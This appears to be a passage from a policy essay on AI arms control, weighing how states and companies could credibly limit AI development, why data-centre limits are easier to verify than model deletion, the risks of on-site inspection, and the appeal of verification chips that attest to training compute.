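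Leaders have a strong reason to keep a general-purpose model, because nothing obvious can replace it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the wider problem that states want to limit military technology without losing its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme solution from the interwar period, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody could secretly prepare a mechanised army. Spies could easily have checked such a ban, but the economic damage would have been unacceptable. A ban on all large AI data centres would be similarly easy to check and expensive. Narrow capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, are much easier to give up.

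A company has less reason than a state to make an irreversible offer, because its competitors cannot threaten it with war and may take its customers if it stops. But a government can bind a company far more firmly than the company can bind itself. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and noted that rival systems had the same weakness. A national offer would therefore have to cover every leading developer. Regulation makes such an offer easier to enforce at home but does little to reassure a foreign rival, because the government can cancel its own orders.

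How easily others can confirm a leader's restraint depends on what the leader gives up. Coe and Vaynman expect states to find warships easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and hard to mistake for anything else. In this respect, a huge data centre is like a warship, while a model is more like a cyber weapon. This is a reason to offer limits on large data centres rather than the deletion of models.

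Limits on what happens inside a site are harder to check, because inspectors might see trade secrets, customers' data and military work in the same building. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for an open society whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms with no military role. American AI companies only partly fit that description. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million.

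A neutral inspector could help if both sides trusted it, but the CIA reportedly used inspection visits in Iraq to contact people plotting against Saddam. The sensor in the missile treaty is a better precedent because it revealed one fact while protecting other secrets. A chip that could prove how much training it had done, without revealing the model, would do the same for AI and make an agreement much easier to accept.
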